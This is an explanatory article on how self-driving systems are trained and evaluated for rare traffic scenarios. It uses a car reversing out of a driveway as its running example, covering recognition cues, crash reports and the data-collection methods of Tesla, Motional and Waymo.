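# Training self-driving cars on specific traffic scenarios, and how well the training carries over to rare situations

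## How self-driving systems learn, and why most situations are rare

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras and often also radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Some of these cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, while others need a driver to watch the road and take over when the system errs. In both kinds, much of the driving skill now comes from machine learning. To teach a system to get round a parked van, for example, engineers collect recordings of drivers doing it instead of writing out the steps. They then adjust a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, until its outputs fit the recordings.

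When a self-driving car handles a kind of situation badly, the natural fix is to collect more recordings of that kind and train on them. Engineers call a kind of situation a scenario, defined by what road users do and where, such as a car cutting in on a motorway or a pedestrian stepping out at a junction. But the recordings never include every type of vehicle, lighting condition and road surface, and a very large number of scenarios occur only rarely. The difficult question is how far the training carries over to these rare scenarios.

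### Perception, prediction and planning

On a narrow residential street, a delivery van stands half on the pavement with its side door open, a cyclist is coming up behind it, and an oncoming car is forty metres away.

Perception detects what is around the car. It turns pixels and laser returns into something like a list (van, stationary; cyclist, 15 km/h; oncoming car, 40 km/h) and identifies the stretch of road that is free to drive on. Prediction forecasts what each of them will do over the next several seconds, in this case that the cyclist will move out around the van and the oncoming car will hold its course. Planning chooses the car's own path, which here means staying back until the cyclist is clear and the oncoming car has passed. A controller then turns the path into steering and braking.

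### Separate modules and end-to-end models

For most of the field's history, engineers built these tasks as separate modules, each passing its output to the next. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, credits this design with making faults easy to trace. If the car comes too close to the cyclist, an engineer can check whether perception missed her, prediction got her path wrong or planning left too little room. But errors carry forward, so a misread traffic light in an early module becomes a wrong path in a later one. Information is also lost between modules. Kapse notes that a typical object detector passes on a box and a label and drops the rest of the scene. In the street above, the planner would receive "van, stationary" but not the open door from which a courier may step.

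An end-to-end model is one trained network that maps sensor input directly to a driving path, or in some designs to steering and pedal commands. By Kapse's account, a road-following system called ALVINN did this as early as 1989, using a layer of just 29 units to turn a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a smaller laser range image into a steering direction. Today's systems apply the same idea at a larger scale. Tesla moved its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, to a single network with version 12 in 2024, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says the company switched because, although separate modules were easier to debug, "codifying human values was really difficult".

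Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, has stopped short of that. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice-president of onboard software, said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems don't meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, since its head start of 200 million driverless miles is worth less if better models let rivals catch up quickly. The two camps are also closer than their slogans suggest. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end, so that errors in the final path are used to correct even the earliest layers. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous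 Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the architectural question as where to place the interfaces that engineers can inspect, rather than whether to be modular or end-to-end.

The choice between a modular system and a single large network matters less for rare situations than one might expect, because the networks inside a modular system learn from examples in much the same way.

### What training minimises

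In supervised learning, every training example pairs an input with a right answer, such as a camera image and the boxes a person has drawn round the cars in it. Training compares the network's output with the right answer, computes an error and changes the network's adjustable numbers slightly to reduce it. This is repeated over many batches of examples. Imitation learning is supervised learning in which the right answer is what a human driver did. The input is the scene, and the answer is the path the driver took over the next few seconds. Fleets of ordinary cars are a useful source of data because their drivers supply the answers by driving.

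Both methods minimise an average error over the training data. Grouped by type of situation, it is

average error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

where each p is the share of training examples that belong to one type and each e is the network's average error on that type. The shares together describe the training distribution, the mix of situations and conditions in the data from which a model learned.

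Suppose that one training example in 10,000 shows a courier stepping out of a van, and that the network's error on those examples is 100 times its error on the rest. If the ordinary error is 1, the average is about 1.01. Learning the courier case perfectly would lower the average by about one per cent, and so would a one per cent improvement in ordinary driving. The average doesn't reflect the fact that an error in the courier case can injure someone, while an error in ordinary driving can make the ride slightly jerky. A large network may well reduce both errors, so it will not necessarily fail in a situation that is rare in the training data, but a low average error is not evidence that it handles that situation well.

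Developers can make one scenario count for more in training by adding examples of it or by penalising errors in it more heavily. Many also add a phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and receives a score based on what happens. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect most of the safety gains to come from this phase, because the score can reward wide margins and punish collisions, while imitation rewards only similarity to a human driver. That seems right, but reinforcement learning also maximises an average, taken over the situations in the simulator.

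### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Imitation has a weakness that appears only once the model drives. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of recovering from the edge. When the model drifts slightly, it reaches positions that were rare in its training data, makes more mistakes there, and drifts further.

Open-loop evaluation cannot reveal drift, because an engineer compares a predicted path with a recorded one without letting the model's actions change the scene. Every prediction starts again from where the human driver was, so drift never builds up. This kind of evaluation also marks down good driving that differs from the recording. If the recorded driver waited three seconds behind the van, a model that would wait five scores badly, though both are safe. The score can also reward a model for using the wrong cue. Xu, Lin and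 colleagues (2025) point out in *WOD-E2E* that on nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, extrapolating the car's own past motion does well without any camera images. Past motion is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the real cause, and so fails elsewhere.

Closed-loop evaluation lets the model drive, usually in simulation, so that its actions affect what happens next. If the model drifts, the test shows the car in the wrong lane. In simulation, the results depend on the simulator, whose images and road users may not resemble real ones. Guan and colleagues treat results from the two kinds of test as different claims, and found cases in the literature where models' rankings reverse from one kind of test to the other.

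### The long tail

Each self-driving system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds and weather in which its developers intend the car to drive itself. Excluding snow or motorways removes many situations, but plenty of rare ones remain. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on building driving simulations from dashcam video, describes the scenarios within a fixed domain as heavy-tailed. Each further hour on the road yields mostly common scenarios, and the rare ones cost more and more to collect.

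The long tail consists of the many types of situation that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the risk. A simple power law illustrates how rare they can be. Under this law, a type's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common type is a tenth as frequent as the first, and the thousandth is a thousandth as frequent. If there are 100,000 types and a car meets the most common once every 10 miles, it meets the rarest about once every million miles.

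*Illustration only: the situation types and all the figures are invented.*

| Rank of the type | Example | How often a car meets each type | Share of all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | The car ahead brakes for a red light | once in 10 to 100 miles | 24% |
| 11–100 | A car reverses out of a driveway into the road | once in 110 to 1,000 miles | 19% |
| 101–1,000 | A removal van blocks the whole lane | once in 1,010 to 10,000 miles | 19% |
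| 1,001–10,000 | A mattress slides off the roof of the car ahead | once in 10,010 to 100,000 miles | 19% |
| 10,001–100,000 | A loose horse trots through a junction | once in 100,010 to 1,000,000 miles | 19% |

The last two rows cover the types of situation that a car meets less than once in 10,000 miles. There are 99,000 of these types, and each accounts for a nearly negligible share of encounters. Together they account for 38% of encounters, and for the same share of the driving if every encounter takes up the same length of road.

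The 38% is a rough figure. It would be 24% with 10,000 types, 48% with a million, and about 2% if frequency fell with the square of the rank. It also depends on how finely the types are divided, since "a car reverses out of a driveway" becomes hundreds of much rarer types once vehicle, light and weather count. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) gives some evidence of power laws on the road. It reports that one fits driving behaviour, including rare dangerous events, but this finding is about behaviour, not how often each scenario occurs. Rare situations are also not always hard. A man on stilts on the pavement calls for no special skill, and when Xu and colleagues searched driving logs for situations that were both unusual and challenging, they kept only about 0.03%.

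Rarity slows learning by more than the shortage of examples would suggest. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye derive this for a toy network. If a rare type of situation makes up a fraction p of the data, its examples move the relevant adjustable number in the right direction by a total of about pT over T training steps. Common examples move the same number about at random, because several actions are correct in them and each recording shows only one. These random movements partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The useful movement exceeds this noise once T reaches roughly 1/(d·p²), so a type ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many training steps.

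Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Training uses each batch of data to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to move the model's adjustable numbers. If only one event in a million carries safety information, then under their assumptions the estimate has at least a million times the variance it would have if the calculation left out the uninformative events. Their first remedy is therefore to train only on the informative events. They add that the model needs near misses, in which a car avoided a crash, as well as crashes.

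Both derivations assume that learning doesn't carry over to rare situations, though the main hope is that it does. Liu and Feng define ordinary events as contributing nothing on average, and in the Mobileye construction no rare example helps to predict the answer to any other. A real network may carry over a good deal from ordinary braking to emergency braking. Nebot and Berrio Perez believe that large driving models do this, and point to sensible behaviour around construction zones and emergency vehicles that nobody programmed. We need experiments to find out how much carries over, because the derivations can't show it.

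### Three kinds of gap

A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike the training data, either because it contains something new or because it combines familiar things in a new way.

A rare event is missing from the training data because it seldom happens. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares the problem to learning a lottery's payouts from a million tickets. The sample would probably include no jackpot, though the jackpot matters most. Engineers can at least name such an event, so they can search for it, stage it on a test track or simulate it.

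A common event in rare conditions is easier to overlook. People reverse out of driveways every day, but seldom in fog. A developer who counts examples of reversing will find thousands and may conclude that the data is complete. "Rare" here means rare in the data, not necessarily on the road. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a dataset of a thousand nine-second scenarios, counts night driving as long-tail because 88% of its scenarios are in daytime. Koopman goes further and defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however ordinary it is on the road. Guo, Kurup and Shah (2018) stress in *Is it Safe to Drive?* that conditions also change what people do. A wet evening therefore changes how a cyclist behaves as well as how the street looks.

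No one can search for an event that no one has thought to describe. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) argues that it is impossible to anticipate every rare case because the operational design domain is open. Even an unanticipated event may involve only familiar things. In Koopman's example, a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and go on, but if a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Koopman had warned earlier, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that repeatedly driving until something fails and then fixing it might not work if the tail of rare surprises is heavy enough.

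A car reversing out of a driveway into the road will serve as the running example. The scenario is simple to describe and common enough for developers to collect many examples. The car starts from a standstill and backs across the pavement into the self-driving car's path, often with a hedge or a parked car blocking its driver's view. A pickup backing out with a boat on a trailer is a rare event, while a dark hatchback backing out in heavy rain at dusk is a common event in rare conditions. An empty car rolling down a sloping drive after its handbrake has failed is the kind of event that developers might not think to list.

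## Recognising a car that is reversing out of a driveway

A self-driving car is travelling at 40 km/h along a residential street. Ahead on the right, a hatchback stands in a driveway, facing the garage, with its rear bumper four metres from the self-driving car's path. Nearly every car in that position stays where it is. If this one backs out, accelerating at 1 m/s², it will reach that path in just under three seconds.

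With a half-second delay and firm braking (4 m/s²), the self-driving car needs 21 metres to stop. If it brakes half as hard, it needs 36 metres. At its initial speed, the car covers the extra 15 metres in 1.4 seconds, so a system that recognises 1.4 seconds sooner that the hatchback is reversing out can make a gentle stop instead of a hard one.

*Planning Accommodations for Reversing Vehicles* (2023), a US patent application, describes one detailed public design for recognising a reversing car. The robotaxi company Zoox applied for the granted patent of the same title in 2019, with Akella, Ghafarianzadeh and Siebert (2023) as the inventors, and the legal database Justia lists Zoox as its owner in *Patents Assigned to Zoox, Inc*. Zoox's vehicles may not work this way, but the patent is still useful because the design is modular and the inventors name each cue. An end-to-end model would have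 to learn the same cues from recordings without anyone listing them.

### Detecting the car and reading its lights

In the Zoox design, a detector first draws a box round each vehicle and crops the camera image to that box. A second network then searches the crop for lamps and classifies them as showing reverse, not showing reverse or hidden from view. The inventors claim that a single image can be enough, which saves computing power and lets the system check more vehicles at once.

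A single image of a car with its white reversing lamps lit can be misleading. In many automatic cars, the selector passes through reverse on its way from park to drive, so the lamps flash when the car is about to go forwards. Some cars also light them for a few seconds when the owner unlocks the doors. A few more frames would usually show whether the car is reversing.

The inventors acknowledge that another object may hide the reversing lamps, the bulbs may have failed, or the driver may not have selected reverse yet. The last problem affects every car that reverses. Drivers often select reverse only a moment before they move, so a system that waits for the lamps loses much of the early warning it needs.

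The viewing angle is also a problem in driveways. When a car is parked nose-in, its reversing lamps point straight back across the road, but the self-driving car approaches from the side. When it is 30 metres away, its line of sight is about 82 degrees off the direction of the hatchback's lamps, and at 10 metres it is still 68 degrees off. The inventors' worked examples are mostly about parking, where the self-driving car follows the other vehicle and looks almost directly at its lamps.

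The signs that a vehicle is reversing depend on its type. A van's reversing lamps may be low in the bumper or high beside the doors, and an open rear door can cover them. A boat on a trailer hides the lamps of the pickup towing it, and small trailers often have no reversing lamps of their own. An electric car has ordinary reversing lamps but no exhaust or engine-starting sound. Lorries and some vans beep when they reverse. The inventors include such sounds among their cues, and sound is one of the few signs that a self-driving car can detect through a hedge.

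In the dark, a car's reversing lamps stand out and light up the pavement behind it before it moves. But darkness hides the car's outline, its front wheels and the driver. Low sun can wash out a lit lamp or glint off an unlit one so that it looks lit. Snow can cover the lamps, and a bank of cleared snow beside the drive may hide the lower half of the car.

### Using the car's angle, the map and other drivers

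When the lamps are hidden or broken, the design gives more weight to other cues, such as the vehicle's angle to the lane. This angle is good evidence beside a parking space, where a car that has stopped at a slant is probably about to back in. It's much weaker evidence in a driveway, where a car stands at roughly a right angle to the road whether or not it is about to leave. There, the angle becomes informative only once the car starts to turn.

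The direction a car faces as it leaves a driveway affects how a system can recognise it. May Mobility (2025), which runs self-driving shuttles, reported to California's motor vehicle department that a car had pulled out of a driveway in Martinez "at the last second" and hit the side of its vehicle. That car was facing the road, so it would have shown no reversing lamps. A system that had learned to spot only reversing cars could have missed it, although the danger to the car on the road is much the same.

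Zoox's robotaxi has no fixed front or back, according to NVIDIA's *Sustainable and Attainable*, so it can drive forwards both into and out of a driveway. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, exempted Zoox from parts of eight federal safety standards in its *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*. The exemption allows Zoox to deploy the vehicle commercially, so other companies' cars may soon encounter more of them.

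The map shows that the hatchback is in a driveway. *Planning Accommodations for Reversing Vehicles* treats "driveway" as a type of lane, alongside traffic lanes and parking lanes. The network receives the type of lane the vehicle occupies and the types of the lanes next to it. The lane type changes how other cues should be interpreted. A stationary car at right angles to the road is normal in a driveway, but in a traffic lane it may be halfway through a three-point turn. The map also works in fog, darkness and snow, when the cameras can't detect the boundary between the driveway and the lawn.

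Someone has to label the map before the car can use it. In Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos*, Waymo's staff described recording a place with the cars' sensors, removing pedestrians and other moving things, and labelling what remained, down to the direction of angled parking stalls. If a family had recently started parking on their front garden, the map wouldn't show it as a parking space until someone updated it. Even a perfect map wouldn't show whether anyone was in a parked car.

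Other drivers' behaviour can also indicate that a car is about to reverse, because someone who notices it may hang back to let it out or speed up to get past first. The inventors therefore feed the distances and speeds of surrounding vehicles into the network. If there is other traffic, this can reveal a reversing car that the self-driving car's sensors can't detect, for instance when a hedge blocks their view but the driver ahead can see past it.

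### Estimating whether the car is about to move

The network uses these cues to choose one of three outputs: reversing, not reversing, or intending to reverse. "Intending to reverse" covers a vehicle that hasn't started backing up but probably will soon, for example within three or five seconds. If the reversing lamps then come on, the system changes the label to "reversing". The inventors also allow for simpler versions, such as a yes-or-no answer.

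The intermediate state provides the early warning. In the patent's main example, a car ahead brakes beside a row of parked vehicles with an empty space among them. It then steers away from the row, which makes little sense unless the driver means to back in. Each observation raises the estimated likelihood that the car will reverse, and all of them come before the white lamps light up.

A car in a driveway shows far fewer signs of what it is about to do. The design compares a vehicle's speed with the speed limit because drivers looking for a space go slowly, but a parked car is always far below the limit, so the comparison doesn't help to show whether it is about to leave. The remaining signs are small: someone gets in, the brake lights come on, or the front wheels turn. The design uses both brake lights and wheel angle, but a camera approaching from the side may capture them only briefly,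 and a hedge can hide them completely.

The slope of the driveway also matters. If it runs down to the road, a car can begin to roll as soon as the driver releases the brake. If the handbrake fails, the car can roll with nobody inside and no lights on. If the driveway climbs from a sunken garage, the sensors may not detect the car until its rear comes over the top. The driver also has to use more power to climb, so the car may reach the road faster than one leaving a flat driveway.

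When the system can't see into a driveway, the cautious choice is to slow down before anything comes into view. Waymo staff told Popular Science that the company's cars creep past walled rubbish enclosures in car parks, because a pedestrian or a loose trolley might emerge from behind them. Creeping past every hedge on a suburban street would be intolerable for passengers and for the drivers behind, but a smaller reduction in speed still helps a good deal. Under the same assumptions as before, slowing from 40 to 30 km/h cuts the stopping distance under firm braking from 21 metres to about 13.

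The network learns its three states from labelled images. People or software can label whether the lamps were lit, and the recording shows which way the vehicle moved in the seconds before and after the image. Labelling movement this way takes little work, but it doesn't capture the driver's intention. If a driver selects reverse, sees the recording car coming and waits for it to pass, the example is labelled "not reversing". Many such examples would teach the network that a car with its lamps on tends to stay put, when in fact these drivers waited because they had seen the recording car, and another driver may not look.

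### Predicting the path and choosing a response

If the system classifies the hatchback as reversing or about to reverse, it must then predict where the car will go. The Zoox design represents the scene as an overhead image, with separate layers for lanes, other objects and so on. From this image, a network predicts the car's likely positions one, two and three seconds ahead, each with a probability. For a car leaving a driveway, the main uncertainty is which way the driver will turn the rear of the car. The inventors also describe a cruder fallback, which assumes the car keeps reversing at its current speed for up to three seconds.

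The planner then marks out an area to avoid along the predicted path, as wide as the reversing vehicle plus a margin. The inventors suggest a margin of 20% of the vehicle's width, which is 36 centimetres for a hatchback 1.8 metres wide. The margin has to allow for errors in the predicted path and for the car's front corners, which swing outwards when it reverses with the steering wheel fully turned.

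A pickup with a boat trailer doesn't fit this scheme well. To send the trailer one way, the driver first has to steer the other way, then keep correcting because the angle between trailer and truck tends to grow. The pickup therefore starts by moving away from the direction the boat will go. A network trained only on cars could predict the wrong side of the road, and a 20% margin would not correct that error.

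In the patent, the self-driving car can wait, drive round the predicted path or back up to make room. Waiting is usually safest if the car can stop short of the driveway. Driving round may mean entering the oncoming lane, which requires a clear view ahead and some confidence that the hatchback won't come further than predicted. A self-driving car can also sound its horn, which has little downside and may stop a driver who hasn't looked, but this won't help if the other car is rolling with nobody in it.

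Braking too readily also causes problems. If a robotaxi passed 50 cars parked in driveways every mile, and its network wrongly classified 1% of them as about to reverse, braking each time would mean braking unnecessarily once every two miles. Passengers would complain, and drivers behind might run into it. Developers therefore have a reason to match the robotaxi's response to the probability that a car will reverse, so that it slows slightly at a weak sign and brakes hard only at a strong one.

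### Shortcuts from daytime saloon cars

If a developer trained this system on whatever its cars happened to record, and the recordings mostly showed saloon cars and hatchbacks in daylight, several shortcuts would fit the data well.

The simplest shortcut a network can learn is to label every car in a driveway "not reversing". If one in 500 backs out while the recording car is passing, that label is right 99.8% of the time. Developers can counter this by adding examples of cars that do back out, but the network may then learn to tell the two groups apart by the wrong feature.

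In daytime recordings, a network would be able to tell reversing cars from parked ones well by detecting the reversing lamps as a pair of white patches at the height of a saloon's tail lamps. At night, a car parked nose-out with its headlights on shows a similar pair. A network that relies on the patches could brake for that parked car but fail to brake for a reversing pickup whose lamps are hidden behind a boat.

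The self-driving car's own speed is a subtler shortcut. In many recordings, the human driver has already noticed the reversing car and lifted off the accelerator, so falling speed predicts that a car is backing out. When the network is driving, no human slows the car first, so its speed stays constant and the network may predict that no car is backing out. This is similar to the past-motion shortcut that Xu and colleagues pointed out in nuScenes.

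The behaviour of surrounding traffic could mislead a network in a similar way. When drivers ahead slow down, that is real evidence, and the Zoox inventors include it deliberately. But if nearly all the training examples come from busy streets, the network may learn to wait for other drivers to react, and may then do badly on an otherwise empty road.

Only an experiment can show which of these shortcuts, if any, a particular network has learned. One way to break the false connections is to stage scenes in which a test driver switches on the reversing lamps without moving, or rolls backwards with the lamps off. Waymo has staged more general scenes at a former air base in California. Its staff told Popular Science that they had cars reverse out of parking spaces there and made the scenes harder by adding pedestrians and people carrying large objects.

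### Driveway crashes reported to NHTSA

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* reproduces 2,686 of these reports from 11 manufacturers. They describe at least five crashes in which a car backed out of a driveway into a Waymo vehicle that was driving itself. Four of the Waymo vehicles were stationary and the fifth was moving at 1 mph. Waymo reported no injuries in any of these crashes.

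The earliest of the five crashes, described in Waymo's *Report 30270-1949*, happened in San Francisco in December 2021. The Waymo car, with a test driver on board, had stopped for pedestrians on a crossing when a car backed slowly out of an adjacent driveway into its right rear bumper. Waymo later corrected the lighting entry and refiled the crash as *Report 30270-1983*, so a count of report numbers will include it twice.

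Waymo's *Report 30270-6131* (2023) describes a collision in Phoenix in July 2023, when a car reversed out of a driveway across the street from a Waymo car standing at the kerb and hit the Waymo car's rear bumper. Waymo's *Report 30270-8616* (2024) describes a collision in San Francisco in August 2024, when a Waymo car was slowing for a queue of traffic and another car backed into its right rear side. The other driver then left the scene.

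The two remaining crashes happened while Waymo cars were stopping for passengers in San Francisco. Waymo's *Report 30270-9568* (2025) describes a pickup in the rain in December 2024, when a car backed out of the driveway beside the Waymo vehicle and scraped its rear corner. In Waymo's *Report 30270-9854* (2025), a car reversed into a Waymo vehicle that had stopped to let a rider out after sunset, at 6:21 p.m. in January.

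Five crashes don't give a rate, but they do suggest that cars routinely back out in front of, behind and into robotaxis, and that recognition alone may not prevent contact. The narratives describe how the vehicles moved and where they touched, but not what Waymo's software had detected. Even immediate recognition would leave a robotaxi with only its horn when pedestrians or a queue block the way forwards, or when a passenger is climbing in or out and moving could be more dangerous than a dented bumper.

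The car may have a better chance of avoiding a collision earlier, when it chooses where to stop. In the December 2024 crash, the other car reversed behind the Waymo vehicle, which had presumably stopped close to the driveway entrance. A planner with driveways on its map could favour stopping at a kerb that no parked car needs to cross. In parts of San Francisco, driveways are so close together that there may be no such kerb nearby, and the passenger would have to walk.

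None of the five narratives describes a Waymo car driving at speed into a car that was backing out, which is what a plain failure of recognition would look like. This is only partly reassuring, because the five are not a full count. Drivers also reverse into robotaxis from places other than driveways, and the reports describe this in different ways. In Waymo's *Report 30270-10951*, the other car backed out of a parking stall at the kerb, and in Transdev Alternative Services' *Report 30531-2788*, a parked car "began reversing into the street". A search for the word "driveway" would miss both reports, although the self-driving car's task is nearly identical.

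Companies write the filings themselves, and NHTSA warns that they may be incomplete or unverified, since a company has to file within a set time whether or not it has checked the facts. NHTSA also streamlined the reporting requirements in its third amendment of the order, so a fall in reports needn't mean fewer bumps.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody has to report an avoided crash, though one occasionally becomes public. Reid (2025), in *Video shows self-driving Waymo's impressive 1-second reaction*, describes a Reddit clip in which a car backs into a Waymo vehicle's path at night, and the Waymo sounds its horn and steers clear. People share clips like this because they are impressive, so the clips can't show how often the manoeuvre succeeds. To measure that, Waymo would need to count all such encounters in its driving logs, including routine ones in which the robotaxi only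 slowed a little.

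## Finding and collecting examples of one scenario

To train a network on cars reversing out of driveways, a developer needs thousands of recordings of cars backing out and many of cars staying parked in driveways. Recording at random captures enough parked cars but hardly any reversing ones. If one clip in 500 showed a car reversing, a reviewer would have to watch about 500 clips to find an example. Developers therefore use software in customers' cars to pick out relevant moments, search the logs they have already stored, or have test drivers act out the scene.

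### Recording in customers' cars

Customers' cars drive far more miles than any test fleet. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) says Tesla ships its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles. If each drove 30 miles a day, together they would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles situation about 39 times a day. But Tesla can't store all that video. In an earlier talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) described refining "500 years of driving" down to the part worth training on. Much of this filtering happens inside the car, where a trigger (a rule or small classifier) selects which moments to record and upload.

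*System and method for obtaining training data* (Karpathy, 2025) explains how to build a trigger from very few examples. Tesla filed this patent application in 2019, when Andrej Karpathy was its head of AI, and the European Patent Office granted it in 2025. The patent is still the most detailed public account of the method, though Tesla's current software may differ.

Engineers begin with a small labelled set, perhaps 100 to 1,000 images, some showing the scenario and some not. They run each image through the network that the cars already use for driving, and take the numbers that come out of one of its intermediate layers. If there are 1,024 of these numbers, the trigger can be as simple as a weighted sum:

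score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄ + b

Each x is a number from the driving network, each w is a weight learned from the labelled images, and b is a constant. In Karpathy's example, scores run from −1 (almost certainly not the scenario) to +1 (almost certainly the scenario), and the car keeps the recording if the score passes a threshold such as 0.5. A few hundred examples can be enough because the driving network already detects wheels, lamps and kerbs, so the trigger only has to learn which combination of them indicates the scenario. The sum takes very little computing. Karpathy describes a car that stores up to 100 triggers and runs 20 to 40 of them at a time.

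The choice of layer affects what a trigger can detect, because later layers keep the information the driving network uses for its output and discard the rest. If that output is "car, stationary", information about whether the reversing lamps are on may be missing from the last layer but still present a few layers earlier. Engineers can train the same trigger on several layers and compare the accuracy of each version.

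They can also attach conditions. Karpathy's examples include recording at most once every 30 minutes, recording tunnels only at dawn and dusk, and recording only after a driver switches off the automated system. A developer that already has thousands of examples of cars reversing in sunshine could use such a condition to collect only examples at dusk or in rain.

Tesla can send a new trigger to cars over the air without changing their driving software. Karpathy suggests that a trigger for cobblestones could begin gathering images within minutes. The car uploads what it has kept, along with details such as the time, place, weather, speed and braking. A person or a larger neural network then removes the false matches, and the remaining clips go on to labelling. According to the patent, collecting data this way may require the customer's consent.

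Data is usually permanently lost unless a trigger flags it. If engineers realise in March that they need examples of pickups with trailers, they can't recover data on the ones that customers' cars passed in February.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a model runs in the car without controlling it, while a human or an older system drives. Software compares the model's output with what happens and logs the disagreements. For example, the model might predict that a hatchback will stay in its driveway, but two seconds later the hatchback is in the road. Or the model might have continued at 40 km/h where the driver braked. The software can save the clip in either case, even if nobody has written a trigger for reversing cars.

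Tesla combined shadow mode with triggers when it built a camera-only version of its driver-assistance system in 2021. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reports that the company had 221 hand-written triggers running in its fleet at the time. Engineers put a new model into cars in shadow mode, studied its predictions, adjusted the triggers, added similar examples to the dataset and retrained the model. After seven rounds, they had a million ten-second videos. According to a reader's notes on the talk, posted on HackMD, shadow mode compared the new network with the older system it was meant to replace.

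Tesla has since said little about the details. In a 2025 talk, Elluswamy listed explicit triggers, small networks for specific scenarios, and comparisons between what the model predicted and what happened. These are essentially the methods of 2021, so Tesla seems to have kept them after switching to an end-to-end model. He gave no updated number of triggers, and in 2026 he told his audience that he didn't want to bore them with the details. According to the release notes reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), Tesla used "infrequent events from the fleet" to improve how the car handles objects that hang or lean into its path. The notes don't include the number of events Tesla collected or a measure of the improvement.

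### Searching stored driving logs

Companies with their own test cars or robotaxis can store far more of each drive and search the recordings later, which is called scenario mining. Its main advantage over triggers is that engineers can run new queries on old recordings.

Uber's former self-driving division, ATG, built an early search engine for driving scenarios. *Searchable Ground Truth* (Ashmawy, Chao and Yi, 2019) describes a pipeline that went through labelled logs at ten frames per second and copied the position and identity of every labelled object into tables. Engineers could then search the tables for scenarios such as left turns with a cyclist present, using a language like SQL, the standard language for databases.

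A query for the driveway scenario might select every vehicle that starts inside a driveway on the map, moves backwards, and enters the road less than 50 metres ahead of the recording car. Each condition depends on data that software or a person has already put in the tables. If the map lacks the driveway, or the detector took the pickup and its boat for two unrelated objects, the query may miss the clip.

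The robotaxi company Motional computes much of this information automatically. It says in *Technically Speaking* (2022) that it annotates its logs with hundreds of searchable attributes, such as each road user's speed, lane and distance from the robotaxi. To find cars cutting in, an engineer combines several of these attributes in one query. Motional computes them on cloud servers after the drive, so it can use much larger models than would fit in a car.

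An attribute search still can't find something for which nobody has defined an attribute. When Motional expanded to Santa Monica, its cars began to meet many pedestrians carrying surfboards, who were absent from its data from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The company's newer tool, Omnitag, uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Such a model could in principle find "a pickup backing out with a boat" from the description alone. In *Why an Exceptional Coach is Needed for Autonomous Vehicles*, Laura Major (2025) says that Omnitag finds valuable data "much faster", but she is Motional's chief executive and gives no figures for how much it finds or misses.

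### Waymo's search through 6.4 million miles

Waymo has published actual numbers. To build WOD-E2E, a public dataset of difficult driving situations, Xu and colleagues used 11 categories:

- construction zones
- intersections
- pedestrians
- cyclists
- manoeuvres on multi-lane roads
- manoeuvres on single-lane roads
- cut-ins
- foreign objects, such as animals or furniture
- special vehicles, mainly emergency vehicles
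- "spotlight" scenes, which staff picked by hand
- others

For most categories, the team wrote rules that used labels Waymo's software had already produced, including the positions and paths of road users and the layout of the road. The pedestrian rules, for instance, find people crossing when an obstruction or bad weather makes them hard to see. For the spotlight category, the team used Gemini, a Google language model that handles images as well as text, to search the database for specific unusual objects.

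Xu and colleagues then tested the procedure on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. The automated search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers rejected 70% of what the search found, leaving roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the original driving.

The 0.03% is the share of miles that the search flagged and reviewers then accepted, not the frequency of difficult situations on the road. The case study doesn't estimate how many long-tail situations the search missed, so the true share could be much higher. The share also depends on where Waymo drives and on what its staff count as long-tail.

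The team also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate scenes from several public datasets for rarity on a scale from 0 to 100, based on front-camera images. The rarest tenth of WOD-E2E averaged about 93, and the dataset scored higher than the others throughout. This is weaker evidence than the mileage, because the ratings reflect how unusual a scene looks, not how often it occurs. The team had also used Gemini to help choose some of the scenes.

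None of the 11 categories is specifically for cars leaving driveways. The nearest is cut-ins, which Xu and colleagues define as an oncoming vehicle crossing the car's path or a vehicle in a neighbouring lane cutting across aggressively. A vehicle backing slowly out of a driveway fits neither description. It could still enter the dataset under "others", but a developer who wanted driveway examples would need to write a separate query.

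### Staging scenes on a test track

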